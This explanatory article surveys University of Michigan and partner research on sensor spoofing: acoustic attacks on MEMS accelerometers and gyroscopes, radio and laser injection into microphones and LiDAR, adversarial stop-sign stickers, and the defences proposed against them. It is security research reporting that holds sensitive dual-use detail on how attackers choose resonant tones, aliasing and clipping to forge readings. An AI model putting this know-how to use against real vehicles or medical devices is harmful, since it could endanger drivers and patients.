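# University of Michigan research on sensor spoofing and attacks on autonomous-vehicle perception

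## From a physical signal to a driving decision

Sensor spoofing means making a sensor report a false but plausible reading. It differs from jamming, which only stops a sensor from reporting anything useful. Autonomous vehicles are an obvious target because a computer steers and brakes them based on readings from their cameras, radar and LiDAR, which measures distance by timing the echoes of its own laser pulses. From the mid-2010s, security researchers at the University of Michigan and partners at other universities developed a series of spoofing attacks. They used sound to shake the moving parts of motion sensors, and laser light to inject speech into microphones and false obstacles into LiDAR scans. Most of these are transduction attacks, which exploit a sensor's physics to turn a stimulus it should ignore or distrust into a trusted reading. In related work, researchers sent false radio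 messages to traffic lights without attacking the sensors.

Much of the earlier research on fooling machine vision altered digital images. The Michigan work examines attacks on the sensor or on the physical scene in front of it. To judge how much these attacks add to the danger, one has to know how a sensor turns a physical event into a number and how the vehicle turns that number into a decision to brake.

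### How a sensor produces a number

An accelerometer measures changes of speed. The common type is a MEMS (micro-electro-mechanical systems) device, which has tiny moving parts on a chip. *WALNUT*, a 2017 study by Trippel, Weisse and colleagues of how these chips respond to sound, describes the design as a small mass on springs. When the chip accelerates, the mass lags behind and the springs stretch. The force on the mass is F = m·a by Newton's second law and F = −k·d by Hooke's law, where k is the stiffness of the springs and d is how far the mass has moved, so a = −k·d/m.

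The chip detects d, the distance the mass has moved, as a change in electrical capacitance, which it converts into a voltage. An accelerometer therefore measures acceleration only indirectly, and anything else that moves the mass by the same distance produces the same voltage.

That voltage goes through signal conditioning before software can use it. An amplifier enlarges it, a low-pass filter passes slow variations and suppresses fast ones, and a digitiser (an analog-to-digital converter) records it at regular intervals as a series of numbers. All of these parts have limits. An amplifier can only output voltages within a certain range, and it clips the peaks of any signal that would exceed it. If it clips the upper peaks harder than the lower ones, a vibration that averaged zero before clipping averages less than zero afterwards, and the filter passes this constant offset along with other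 slow signals. A real filter also doesn't cut off cleanly at one frequency, so it weakens frequencies in a band around the nominal cutoff without removing them.

According to the Nyquist sampling theorem, a digitiser must sample at no less than twice the highest frequency in a signal to record it faithfully. At 1,500 samples a second, the digitiser can therefore faithfully record nothing faster than 750 Hz. If a 5,000 Hz vibration gets through the filter anyway, it completes 5,000/1,500 cycles, or three and a third, between one sample and the next. The digitiser records only the wave's value at each sample, so the three whole cycles leave no trace, and the samples match those of a wave that completes just a third of a cycle between samples. At 1,500 samples a second, that is a frequency of 500 Hz. The software therefore receives a 500 Hz vibration that did not occur, an effect engineers call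 aliasing.

At 4,500 Hz, the vibration completes exactly three cycles between samples, so every sample catches the wave at the same point and the output is constant. In symbols, sampling the wave cos(2πFt + φ) at times t = k/S, with F = N·S, gives cos(2πNk + φ) = cos φ for whole numbers N and k. The accelerometer then reports steady acceleration while it lies still on a table. The size of that reading depends on φ, the point in the cycle at which the samples fall.

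No program can tell the alias from a real slow signal using those samples alone, because the numbers are identical. The filter therefore has to sit in front of the digitiser. A digitiser's input stage acts as a crude filter, but *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) notes that this filter's cutoff is often far above the sampling rate, and so treats a separate anti-aliasing filter as necessary.

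Many kinds of sensor send a faint voltage through the same path of amplifier, filter and digitiser. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) gives a general model of attacks on these sensors. The attacker sends a signal outside the band that the sensor should measure. The signal weakens on the way, and a part of the circuit that wasn't designed as a receiver picks it up. One of the conditioning stages then shifts it down into the band that the software reads.

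### From perception to control

Accelerometer readings are among the many inputs to a vehicle's software. An inertial unit combines accelerometers with gyroscopes, which measure rotation, and the vehicle uses the unit's readings together with GPS to work out its position.

Cameras, LiDAR and radar sense the vehicle's surroundings. A camera produces a flat image, which a neural network turns into a list of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. A LiDAR fires laser pulses in many directions and measures how long each echo takes to return. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an echo that returns after 100 nanoseconds comes from something 15 metres away, since the pulse travels there and back. One sweep produces a point cloud, the set of 3D points where pulses hit something. Radar uses radio waves to measure speed as well as distance, and it still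 works in fog and rain, but its resolution is coarser.

In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey), Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception. They divide the software behind the sensors into perception, planning and control. Perception turns raw readings into a list of what is on the road. Planning works out where the vehicle is, predicts how other road users will move and chooses a path. Control converts the path into steering, acceleration and braking. Each module relies on correct output from the one before it, so an error in perception can affect how the vehicle brakes.

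Several of the Michigan studies attacked Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes how Apollo processes LiDAR data. Each point arrives as three coordinates and an intensity. Apollo uses a detailed map to drop the points that lie off the road, sorts the rest into a grid of 512 by 512 cells, and computes a few summary figures for each cell, such as the greatest height and the number of points. A neural network then estimates the probability that each cell belongs to an obstacle. Apollo joins likely cells into clusters, draws a box around each cluster, and follows the boxes from one sweep to the next to estimate speed and turning. The prediction module extrapolates the obstacles' paths, and the planning module decides whether to stop, yield or change lane.

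Points off the road never reach the neural network, and cells with a low probability never become part of an obstacle. Adding false points to a scan is therefore not enough to create a false obstacle. The attacker also has to get the network to detect them as one, which is a machine learning problem with its own literature.

### Adversarial examples and the attacker's knowledge

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. Take a model M and an input x, say a photograph that M labels correctly. The attacker wants a version x′ that gets the label y′. In the formulation by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner that Cao and colleagues adopt, the task is to solve:

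min ‖x − x′‖ₚ  subject to  M(x′) = y′  and  x′ ∈ X

The attacker looks for the smallest change to x that makes M output the chosen label. The bars denote the size of the change, which for p = 2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The set X contains the valid inputs, which for a photograph might mean that every pixel's brightness stays within the allowed range. This is a targeted attack, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label.

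When x is a digital image and the attacker changes its numbers directly, the result is a pixel perturbation. The changes can be too small for a person to notice, but the attacker needs access to the image after the camera has taken it, which in a car means access to the car's computer. An attacker with that access has little need to alter pixels. The sensor attacks use the same mathematics but redefine X as the set of readings an attacker can produce with a laser, a loudspeaker or paint.

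How an attacker searches for x′ depends on what they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate which changes push the output towards y′, while a black-box attacker has to submit inputs and learn from the labels or confidence scores that come back. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists this "query access" as a separate capability in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

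A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and can do. Trippel and colleagues assume an attacker who wants to take over a system that acts on accelerometer data. The attacker cannot touch the device or read its output, but can buy an identical one, study it, and play sound near the victim. Cao and colleagues assume an attacker at the roadside or in a nearby car who uses a laser to try to create a fake obstacle about five metres in front of the victim. They also give the attacker white-box access to Apollo, arguing that a determined attacker could reverse-engineer the software. This assumption is reasonable for finding out how bad an attack could be, but less useful for estimating how many people could carry it out.

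### Stickers on a stop sign

Altering a physical object falls between changing the pixels of an image and deceiving a sensor. In the best-known case, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov et al., 2017) describes stickers that caused a classifier to label a stop sign "Speed Limit 45". Three of the nine authors, Kevin Eykholt, Chaowei Xiao and Atul Prakash, were at Michigan. The others were at the University of Washington, the University of California, Berkeley, Samsung Research America and Stony Brook University.

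Pixel perturbations do not work in the physical world, for several reasons the paper gives. A camera may not register such small changes, and printers cannot reproduce every colour. Digital methods also alter the background of an image, but an attacker cannot change what is behind a road sign. Most importantly, the sign's distance and angle keep changing as a car approaches.

Eykholt and colleagues looked for a single change to the sign that worked, on average, across many photographs taken from different positions, with brightness and cropping varied artificially. They used a mask to confine the change to patches that resemble graffiti, and added a term to the calculation that penalised colours a printer could not match.

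In the laboratory, the abstract sticker pattern made the classifier output the chosen label from all 15 camera positions, at distances from 5 to 40 feet. The margin was sometimes small. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31. The team then filmed the sign with a phone from a car moving at up to 20 mph, and the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Against a second classifier, it succeeded 80% of the time in the laboratory and 87.5% on the road. The team had built both classifiers and knew them completely, so this was a white-box attack. The researchers also cropped each image to the sign by hand. When they used a partly random crop instead, the success rate for the chosen label fell to an average of 70% for one classifier and 60% for the other, though both still mislabeled the sign in at least 90% of cases.

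Lu, Sibai and colleagues soon challenged the cropping in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). They pointed out that a classifier only labels an image, whereas a vehicle needs a detector, which must first find the sign in a street scene. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the Michigan group's pictures and videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. They argued that close cropping had removed most of the effect of distance and angle.

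Their experiment also has a gap. The stickers had been computed against different models, so their failure to fool detectors is weak evidence that detectors are safe, and Lu and colleagues did not claim that they were. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extended the sticker method to YOLO v2. Posters and stickers made the detector miss a stop sign at distances of up to 30 feet, though the paper calls these results preliminary. Whether the attack would work against a moving vehicle remained an open question.

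In these attacks, the camera correctly records a sign with stickers on it, and the error arises in the model. Sensor spoofing introduces the error one stage earlier, by causing a false sensor reading while the road is unchanged.

### The researchers

Kevin Fu's group came to the subject from medical devices. According to USENIX's *Kevin Fu* page, from his Michigan years, he directed the Archimedes Center for Medical Device Security and the SPQR group (Security and Privacy Research), and a 2008 paper he co-wrote on pacemaker security changed how manufacturers and regulators saw the problem. He was interested in embedded devices, the small computers inside other products, and in whether their sensors can be trusted. *Ghost Talk*, an earlier paper, had already dealt with electromagnetic interference that injects false signals into analog sensors. *WALNUT* came from this lab, and Fu's group supplied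 much of the sensor expertise in the work that followed.

Z. Morley Mao, a professor in the same department, works on networks, mobile and distributed systems, and their security, according to the *Z. Morley Mao* page of CCAT, a transport research centre based at Michigan. Mao's students, including Yulong Cao, first author of the 2019 LiDAR study, studied the software that turns sensor readings into decisions. The two groups worked together on that study. Its project page, *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based AV Perception*, lists nine people, eight of them at Michigan, including Xiao from the stop-sign team.

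Henry Liu is a traffic engineer. His Mobility Transformation Lab, in civil and environmental engineering, studies how traffic flows, how to model and control it, and how to test automated vehicles. He and Mao combined security and traffic engineering in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018), which analysed a US government-sponsored system that sets traffic lights using messages from vehicles. All five authors were then at Michigan.

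Qi Alfred Chen, the first of those five authors, took his doctorate at Michigan and moved to the University of California, Irvine, in 2018, which made Irvine a regular partner. He is listed ninth on the LiDAR project. Yiheng Feng, another of the five, is listed at Purdue University on a later paper with Liu, Mao and Chen. The main outside partner on sensor research was Wenyuan Xu, who was at the University of South Carolina when she co-wrote *WALNUT*. Researchers at Zhejiang University in China and in Tokyo worked with Fu's lab on the later attacks on cameras and microphones.

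## Transduction attacks and the trust that software places in sensors

Kevin Fu and Wenyuan Xu used the term "transduction attack" in 2018, and Chen Yan, Hocheol Shin, Connor Bolton and colleagues adopted it in *SoK: A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security* (2020). The three first authors worked at Zhejiang University, KAIST in South Korea and Michigan. They wrote that such an attack "exploits vulnerabilities in the physics of a sensor to manipulate its output".

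Their definition distinguishes the measurand, the quantity a sensor should measure, from the stimulus, the physical signal used to measure it. An accelerometer's measurand is acceleration and its stimulus is force, while a LiDAR's measurand is the distance to an obstacle and its stimulus is light. In a transduction attack, the attacker supplies a false stimulus without changing the measurand. Warming a temperature sensor with a hairdryer, by contrast, changes the measurand. The air at the sensor is hot, so the reading is correct, even if it is misleading about the rest of the room. Yan and colleagues exclude this case, along with fake fingers on fingerprint readers, because a better sensor would not help. The remedy has to come from elsewhere in the system, such as a check that the finger is alive.

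A rough test is whether a perfect instrument in the same place would give the same reading. If it would, the attacker has changed the physical environment and the sensor has measured it accurately.

### Where the definition stops

Jamming and transduction attacks overlap because "jamming" refers to the attacker's aim and "transduction" to the route. A loud tone can make a gyroscope's output useless or produce a chosen false rotation reading through the same route. Yan and colleagues count both as transduction attacks, classifying the first as denial of service and the second as spoofing.

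A replay attack, which records a genuine signal and sends it again, can target either a sensor or a digital receiver. Sending a delayed copy of a LiDAR's pulse back to it is an attack on a sensor, whereas retransmitting a recorded digital message exploits a receiver that works as intended. Cryptography can defeat the second kind of replay by making each message valid only once, but a sound wave carries no proof of its origin. Ilias Giechaskiel and Kasper Rasmussen, who prefer the term "out-of-band signal injection", argue in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* that nobody can authenticate the conversion of a physical quantity into an electrical one.

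Breaking into the network that carries readings around a car is outside the definition too, since by then the sensor has done its work.

Four cases show how well these boundaries hold.

- **A microphone that responds to light.** A perfect microphone in a silent room would record silence. The attacker has used the wrong kind of signal, and some part of the device has converted it into a voltage, so this is a transduction attack.
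- **A laser that imitates a LiDAR's echo.** A perfect range-finder would report an empty road, so this is also a transduction attack, but an awkward one. The light detector has done exactly what its designers intended, because light of the right wavelength did arrive at that moment. The error comes from the rule that turns arrival time into distance, which assumes that the light is an echo of the LiDAR's own pulse.
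- **A sticker on a stop sign.** A perfect camera would show the sticker, so the sensor is not at fault. Yan and colleagues list the stop-sign study among the attacks outside their scope.
- **A false radio message from a vehicle.** The receiver decodes the message correctly and the sender has lied. No sensor physics is involved, although the software that acts on the message makes a similar mistake in believing it.

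### Why correct code can act on false facts

Programs use a sensor's output as if it were the thing measured. A drone's flight software stores the gyroscope's output as a signed integer and treats it as the aircraft's rotation, but the integer carries no record of how the sensor produced it. In the abstract of *Protecting Analog Sensor Security*, a talk listed by the University of Cambridge, Fu asked why microprocessors "blindly trust input from sensors". Yan and colleagues describe a similar "chain of blind trust" inside the sensor, in which each component assumes that its input is valid and passes on the result.

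The argument's next premise is that physical components respond to more than their designers intended. A wire inside a microphone picks up radio waves, and a moving part responds strongly to vibration near its resonant frequency. The LiDAR case shows that this premise is too narrow, because a sensor can also go wrong by responding to the kind of signal it was designed to detect when that signal comes from the wrong source.

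Ordinary interference satisfies both premises, and engineers have dealt with it for decades. An attacker, however, can choose the signal and when to send it. By testing an identical device, an attacker can find a signal that produces a voltage shaped like a heartbeat, which lightning does not do. Fault-tolerant design also relies on faults being rare, and tests before sale can estimate how often they occur, but an attacker can choose to cause a fault after those tests.

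If this holds, a program with no bugs can do the wrong thing because a sensor gave it a false reading. Tools that search code for flaws will not detect the problem, and a secure processor will sign the false reading just as it would a true one.

The argument applies to a very wide range of devices, since Yan and colleagues count more than 370 types of sensor, many with similar amplifiers and filters. It doesn't show that an attack on any particular product is practical, or that the vehicle or machine using the sensor would respond dangerously. The first large demonstration showed how much the outcome can depend on the specific product and the machine around the sensor.

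### Ghost Talk

*SoK: Security of Cyber-physical Systems Under Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks* (Jiang, Long and colleagues, 2026) traces this line of research to 2009 work by Rasmussen and others, which showed that radio signals could induce currents in implanted medical devices. In 2013, *Ghost Talk* turned this effect into a deliberate attack. Denis Foo Kune and Fu, both then at Michigan, wrote it with Xu, Yongdae Kim of KAIST and others, including two physicians.

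The team targeted analog circuits because their signals are small. A digital chip separates a one from a zero by about a volt, but the signals from a heart or a microphone are around a thousandth of a volt, which a low-power transmitter can match. Heart devices filter out high frequencies, so the team sent them low-frequency signals in the same band as a heartbeat. Most of the microphones they tested had no such filter, so the team could use higher frequencies, which the wiring receives far better.

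The team tested one pacemaker and three implantable defibrillators with a transmitter of about 10 watts. In open air, false signals stopped all four devices from pacing, at median maximum distances of 0.68 to 1.57 metres. One defibrillator gave a shock when the team transmitted a recording of real ventricular fibrillation, a lethal heart rhythm, from as far as 1.67 metres away.

The results were different in salt water, which stands in for the human body in such tests and so is more relevant to patients than open air. With devices and leads fully submerged, none of the four stopped pacing. With only the tips of the leads in the water, the two devices tested responded at 3 and 5 centimetres. A defibrillator inside a synthetic human body responded at up to 8 centimetres, but in only two trials. Foo Kune and colleagues concluded that their results did not reveal an urgent public health risk.

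Consumer microphones had no human body around them to absorb the radio signal. With less than a tenth of a watt, the team injected sound into a Bluetooth headset and webcams from one to two metres away. The song-recognition service Shazam identified the injected music. During a call to a bank's automated line, the team entered a card number and postal code by injecting telephone keypad tones. Speech injected by radio scored an average of 0.72 on a standard index of intelligibility, compared with 0.69 for speech played aloud, possibly because the radio signal bypassed the mechanical limits of the microphone.

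### The sensor as a chain of functions

After *Ghost Talk*, researchers used sound to attack gyroscopes in 2015 and accelerometers in 2017, and ultrasound to attack microphones in 2017. Each attack had its own explanation, and manufacturers tended to fix flaws after they were discovered. Yan and colleagues wanted a single description that sensor designers could use in advance, so they adapted an existing engineering one.

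Engineers describe each component of a sensor by a transfer function, which gives its output for a given input. Component number i takes a legitimate signal xᵢ and some noise nᵢ, and passes on

xᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(xᵢ, nᵢ)

to the next component. With the components joined end to end, the reading is y = f(x₁, n), where x₁ is the original stimulus and n lists the noise at every stage. The addition that describes an attack is small:

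y = f(x₁, n + a′), where a′ᵢ = hᵢ(aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the physical signal that the attacker aims at component i, and a′ᵢ is the electrical disturbance it causes inside the sensor. The function hᵢ relates the two, describing how component i, or the wiring in front of it, picks up a signal it was not designed to receive. The attacker chooses the signals to bring y as close as possible to a desired value ŷ, and a smaller remaining error means a more effective attack.

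Yan and colleagues illustrate this with the microphone attack. Take a silent room, so that x₁ and the noise are both near zero, and suppose the attacker wants the recording to contain a voice, m(t). The microphone element, f₁, plays no part. The attacker aims a radio wave at the wire leading to the amplifier, f₂, and the wire acts as an antenna, which is h₂. The wave is a fast carrier oscillation whose strength rises and falls with the voice, as in AM radio, so the voltage at the amplifier is

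v(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πf꜀t)

where f꜀ is the carrier's frequency. A perfect amplifier would only enlarge this, and since f꜀ is far above the range of hearing, a later filter would remove it. Real amplifiers are slightly nonlinear. Their output is closer to A·v + B·v², with B small. A squared cosine equals one half plus a faster oscillation, so the squared term contributes

B·(1 + m)²/2 = B/2 + B·m + B·m²/2

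together with parts that oscillate at twice the carrier frequency. The filter removes everything fast. It leaves a constant, a weaker distortion and B·m(t), which is the voice. The digitiser then records speech in a silent room. The filter, which should protect the recording, has instead cleaned up the attacker's signal.

Attacks that look unrelated can be described in the same way. Each has an injection step, which gets a disturbance into the circuit, and usually some shaping steps, which turn it into the desired reading. Shaping steps include the squaring above, clipping, aliasing and leakage through an imperfect filter. In the radio attack on microphones, the circuit distorts the injected signal and then filters it. The later ultrasound attack works the same way, with sound in place of radio. In the sound attack on accelerometers, the injected signal leaks through the filter and is then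 aliased. Radio attacks on microphones had already used leakage and aliasing.

Yan and colleagues argue that someone with the model could therefore have predicted both 2017 attacks from earlier ones. This is weak support for the model, because they already knew about both attacks when they built it. Their predictions of future attacks are a better test. They expected that sound could control the output of magnetometers, which sense magnetic fields, and that distortion in the amplifier would give attackers another way to manipulate accelerometers. They did not test either prediction in the paper.

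### Shielding, checks and redundancy

Shielding and filtering can keep out some false signals, but not all of them. In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune and colleagues coated a webcam with conducting material, leaving holes for the lens, buttons and microphone. The coating weakened the injected signal by more than 40 decibels, so an attacker would need over 10,000 times the power. A low-pass filter did about as well. Many of the products they tested had neither, so cheap improvements were available. But shielding cannot cover the opening through which a sensor does its job. A LiDAR, for example, has to let in laser light. Filters remove only what lies outside the sensor's band, and a distorted signal may already be inside that band when it reaches the filter. Yan and colleagues add that a strong filter can then erase the high-frequency traces that would have revealed the attack.

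Software could reject implausible readings. This works against crude attacks, including those that push a component to its limit, which a circuit can detect. But a spoofer aims for a plausible reading, and strict checks also discard true readings. In 2017, the US weather agency NOAA found that an anomaly-detection algorithm had wrongly excluded data from a temperature sensor in Alaska that was not under attack.

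A stronger kind of check has the device act on its surroundings and look for the expected response. Foo Kune and colleagues proposed one for pacemakers. Heart tissue cannot contract again for a short time after a beat, so a pacemaker that detects a beat would immediately send a small pulse. If the beat was real, the tissue should not respond. If the pacemaker detects a second beat, either the tissue responded, which means the first beat was false, or the attacker injected another signal. In both cases the device should stop relying on the sensor and switch to a fallback such as pacing at a preset rate. The team tested the method in a computer simulation of the heart and said that it needed further medical study.

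Sensors that send out their own signal, such as LiDAR, radar and ultrasonic parking sensors, can vary their pulses at random, or sometimes send none and check whether an "echo" arrives anyway. This partly authenticates the physical signal, since the sensor can recognise its own pattern. It works only if the attacker cannot copy the pattern quickly enough, and Yan and colleagues note that more capable attackers may still manage it. Random timing can also help sensors that only receive. An attacker using aliasing must predict when the digitiser will take its samples to control the reading, so irregular sampling makes a steady false reading harder to produce.

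The remaining defence is redundancy, because an attacker would have to deceive enough of a car's sensors in a consistent way. Two copies of one sensor add little, since the same signal may fool both. The sensors should therefore work on different physical principles, which adds expense and takes up space, and the software still needs a way to choose between them when they disagree. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities*, examined sensor fusion, feedback control and machine-learning perception, and concluded that none of the three is a complete defence.

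These replies shift the argument from whether an attack is possible to how difficult it is. An attack needs every step in its chain to work, so a defender can stop it by blocking any one of them. Yan and colleagues therefore recommend defending against every known step, so that an attacker would need a chain made entirely of new ones. This assumes that each defence blocks its step completely. The defences in *Ghost Talk* only weakened the injected signal, and an attacker can compensate with more power or a shorter distance.

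### Revisions since 2020

Yan and colleagues identified two gaps in their model. It had no specific steps for attacks that use the sensor's normal kind of signal and succeed through timing, as false LiDAR echoes do. It also treated component behavior as fixed, although an attacker might change how an amplifier works by disturbing its power supply or heating it.

Xiao and colleagues, all at Zhejiang University, concentrated on why components respond to signals they should not. They divide the flaws into two kinds. In "out-of-range" flaws, the signal is of the intended kind but too strong or at the wrong frequency, such as ultrasound entering a microphone. In "cross-field" flaws, it is of another kind, such as laser light entering a microphone. They treat every attack as a path of energy conversions that ends in an electrical signal, which lets a designer look for untried paths. Like the 2020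 model, theirs leaves out physical adversarial examples. A false echo that matches a LiDAR's own pulse in wavelength and strength, one of the attacks most relevant to cars, does not fit easily into either category.

The line at the digital link has also moved. Selvaraj, Dayanıklı and colleagues had already shown, in *Electromagnetic Induction Attacks Against Embedded Systems* (2018), that an attacker could remotely affect digital signals as well as analog ones, and the commands a system sends out as well as the readings it takes in. A false command to a motor involves no sensor at all. Jiang and colleagues, whose co-authors include Fu and Xu, therefore replace the sensor with a "sampler", meaning any circuit that turns a voltage into discrete data. An ordinary digital input pin qualifies, because it compares a voltage with a threshold to read a one or a zero. They write each sample as

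Samp[n] = S[V(t), C(t), R(t)]

where V is the voltage under measurement, C is the clock that decides when to measure and R is the reference that V is compared with. An attacker can interfere with any of the three. Disturbing the reference changes how the circuit judges a true signal, which goes some way towards filling the second gap that Yan and colleagues named. The sample then feeds a model of the system's state, so the description runs through to what the machine does next.

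Jiang and colleagues' model covers only electromagnetic attacks and is based on a review of more than 80 studies. Most of the attacks need physical access or a position close to the target. Researchers often assume that a bigger amplifier or a better antenna would extend the range, but Jiang and colleagues found this largely unverified. They also warn that proposed defences can give a false sense of security when they lack experimental validation or real-world use, and that security researchers misjudge how much protection electromagnetic compatibility testing provides. Most electronic devices must pass such tests, yet attackers have disrupted or controlled many of them with specially designed signals.

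## Sound that moves accelerometers and gyroscopes

In *Ghost Talk*, radio waves entered a device through its wiring. Sound can enter one stage earlier, by moving the part that does the sensing. MEMS accelerometers and gyroscopes both contain a tiny mass on springs, which vibrates much more strongly at its resonant frequency. Sound gives the mass a rapid series of small pushes. As with a child on a swing, the pushes add up if each one comes at the same point in the motion, and mostly cancel otherwise. Most tones barely move the mass, but a loud tone at the resonant frequency can move it as far as a real acceleration would.

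Engineers already knew that loud noise made MEMS gyroscopes less accurate, and treated this as a performance problem. In 2015, a team at KAIST that included Yongdae Kim, a co-author of *Ghost Talk*, studied it as a way to attack drones.

### Bringing down a drone

A MEMS gyroscope keeps its mass vibrating along one line. When the chip rotates, the Coriolis effect deflects the mass sideways, and the chip calculates the rate of rotation from the size of the deflection. Sound at the right frequency can deflect the mass even when the chip is still.

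In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, Son, Shin and colleagues played tones from 100 Hz to 30 kHz at 15 gyroscope models from four makers, and seven of the models resonated. On the worst-affected axis, the readings of a motionless chip varied about 31 times as much as without the tone. Makers often keep resonant frequencies secret or place them just above the range of hearing, but an attacker can still find them by experiment. The eight models that did not resonate are not necessarily safe, because the datasheets for five of them list resonant frequencies that the team's tests failed to find.

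The team then built two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes and fixed a small speaker to each, 10 cm above the sensor. One drone lost control and fell in all 20 trials. Its flight software compares the measured rotation with the pilot's command and adjusts the rotors to reduce the difference. Because the software did not check the gyroscope's data, the false readings drove the rotor commands back and forth between their upper and lower limits, regardless of the pilot's throttle. The other drone kept flying because its gyroscope resonated only on the vertical axis, and a magnetometer, which works like a compass, also measured its heading.

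An attacker would not normally have a speaker attached to the target. Son and colleagues calculated that a source producing 140 dB at one metre could disrupt the vulnerable drone from 37.58 metres away. They did not test this and acknowledged that aiming sound at a drone in flight is difficult.

### Adding a false acceleration

The sound made the drone's gyroscope useless, but it did not make the gyroscope report any particular value. Trippel and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could choose the reading. They worked with accelerometers, and modelled the output as a sum:

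ŝ(t) = s(t) + A₁A₀ · cos(2πFₐt + φ)

Here s(t) is the true acceleration and the cosine term is the false acceleration that the sound adds. Fₐ is the frequency of the tone, A₀ its amplitude and φ its phase. A₁ describes how effectively the sound moves the mass, and it reaches its maximum of 1 at the resonant frequency.

To check that the effects of motion and sound simply add, the team put an accelerometer on a platform vibrating at 70 Hz and switched a 2.9 kHz tone on and off above it. The output was the 70 Hz vibration, plus the tone's effect whenever it was on.

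A well-designed chip would remove the signal that the sound adds. Most of the accelerometers Trippel and colleagues studied took fewer than 1,500 samples a second, and most resonated above 2,500 Hz, so a filter matched to the sampling rate would block a tone at the resonant frequency before it reached the digitiser. They found two flaws that let the sound affect the readings anyway.

The filter's cutoff may be above the resonant frequency or too close to it. The tone then reaches the digitiser, which samples it too slowly, so the readings fluctuate as if the chip were shaking. The amplifier may also be unable to handle the large signal from a resonating mass, and clip the wave unevenly. This creates a constant offset that passes through even a good filter. The chip then outputs a steady acceleration, which the paper compares to being on a launching rocket. Trippel and colleagues built a separate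 attack on each flaw.

### Output biasing and output control

Output biasing exploits the weak filter. The attacker first has to turn the fluctuating readings into a steady one. In the paper's example, a chip resonates at 3,280 Hz and takes 150 samples a second. Between samples, a vibration at that frequency completes 21.87 cycles, slightly fewer than 22. Each sample therefore catches the wave a little earlier in its cycle than the one before, and the readings trace a false 20 Hz wave.

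The attacker now raises the tone by 20 Hz to 3,300 Hz, which is exactly 22 × 150. The mass still responds strongly, because these chips resonate over a band of frequencies. Exactly 22 cycles now pass between samples, so the cosine keeps the same value from one sample to the next, and the reading is

ŝ = s + A₁A₀ · cos φ

The sound adds a constant error to the measured acceleration. This error equals the wave's amplitude if the samples fall on the peaks, is zero if they fall where the wave crosses zero, and is negative if they fall in the troughs.

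The attacker can then turn this constant offset into a changing signal. Varying the loudness of the tone changes the offset's size but not its sign, while shifting the phase can make it positive or negative. To demonstrate this control, Trippel and colleagues made the graph of an accelerometer's output spell "WALNUT" while the chip lay still.

The attacker can shift the phase of the tone but does not know when the digitiser takes its samples, so setting the phase offset φ precisely requires some view of the sensor's output. Small irregularities in the digitiser's timing also disrupt the match between the tone and the sampling. The team controlled the digital accelerometers, which timed their samples imprecisely, for only one or two seconds. It controlled analog accelerometers connected to a more precise digitiser for tens of seconds.

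Output control exploits clipping in the amplifier, which avoids the timing problem. Suppose the vibration jumps between +4 and −4, and the amplifier cannot go above +3 or below −2. Clipping shifts the average from zero to +0.5. The filter removes the rapid jumping and passes the average, so the digitiser receives a steady 0.5 whenever it samples. A louder tone can clip more heavily and change the offset, so the attacker can control the shape of the output signal by varying the loudness. The attacker does not need to know the sampling rate, and the control can last as long as the sound does.

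The drawback is that the amplifier determines the direction of the offset. If it clips the lower half of the wave harder, the false acceleration is always positive.

### Results from 20 models

The team tested two chips of each of 20 models from five makers. Each chip sat still on a table in a soundproof chamber while a speaker played tones from 2 to 30 kHz at about 110 dB. The speaker hung 10 cm above the chip so that its vibrations could not travel through the table. The team took 256 readings at each frequency. A wide spread indicated a weak filter, and a shift in the average indicated a clipping amplifier. The team counted any change of at least 0.1 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity.

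Fifteen models gave fluctuating readings, which made them vulnerable to output biasing, and 13 gave shifted readings, which made them vulnerable to output control. Eleven models had both flaws and three showed no effect. Across the affected models, the largest false reading ranged from 0.13 g to 7.9 g.

Both chips of each model behaved identically, which supports the assumption that an attacker can learn about a victim's sensor by buying another one, although two chips is a small sample. Son and colleagues had tested 12 chips of each of three gyroscope models. The 12 chips of one model differed in how strongly they responded, but all resonated in the same narrow band.

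All 15 models tested from Analog Devices, Bosch, InvenSense and STMicroelectronics gave fluctuating readings. None of the five Murata models, which are made for cars, did. Three of them showed no resonance, and the other two gave errors of 0.13 g and 0.15 g, barely above the threshold.

The study found 75% of models vulnerable to output biasing and 65% to output control, but these figures are a poor guide to the sensors in cars because most of the vulnerable models were for phones, fitness trackers, medical devices and similar products. The one clear exception was an Analog Devices chip for car alarms and hill-start assistance, which helps drivers pull away on a slope. It had both flaws and gave false readings of up to 1.3 g. The team tested only the chip, so the result doesn't establish what a car using it would do.

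Trippel and colleagues noticed that most of the unaffected chips were larger than the others, which suggests that the size of the moving parts matters. A louder sound, or one above 30 kHz, might affect a chip that showed no resonance in these tests.

### Fake steps and a toy car

To find out how false readings would affect a product, the team first attacked a Fitbit One, a wearable step counter. A fluctuating reading resembles walking, so the attack did not need a steady offset or a chosen waveform. In about 40 minutes, a tone at the accelerometer's resonant frequency registered 2,100 steps on the motionless device. The steps earned 21 points on a website that rewards exercise. The researchers did not claim any rewards, and they notified the manufacturers.

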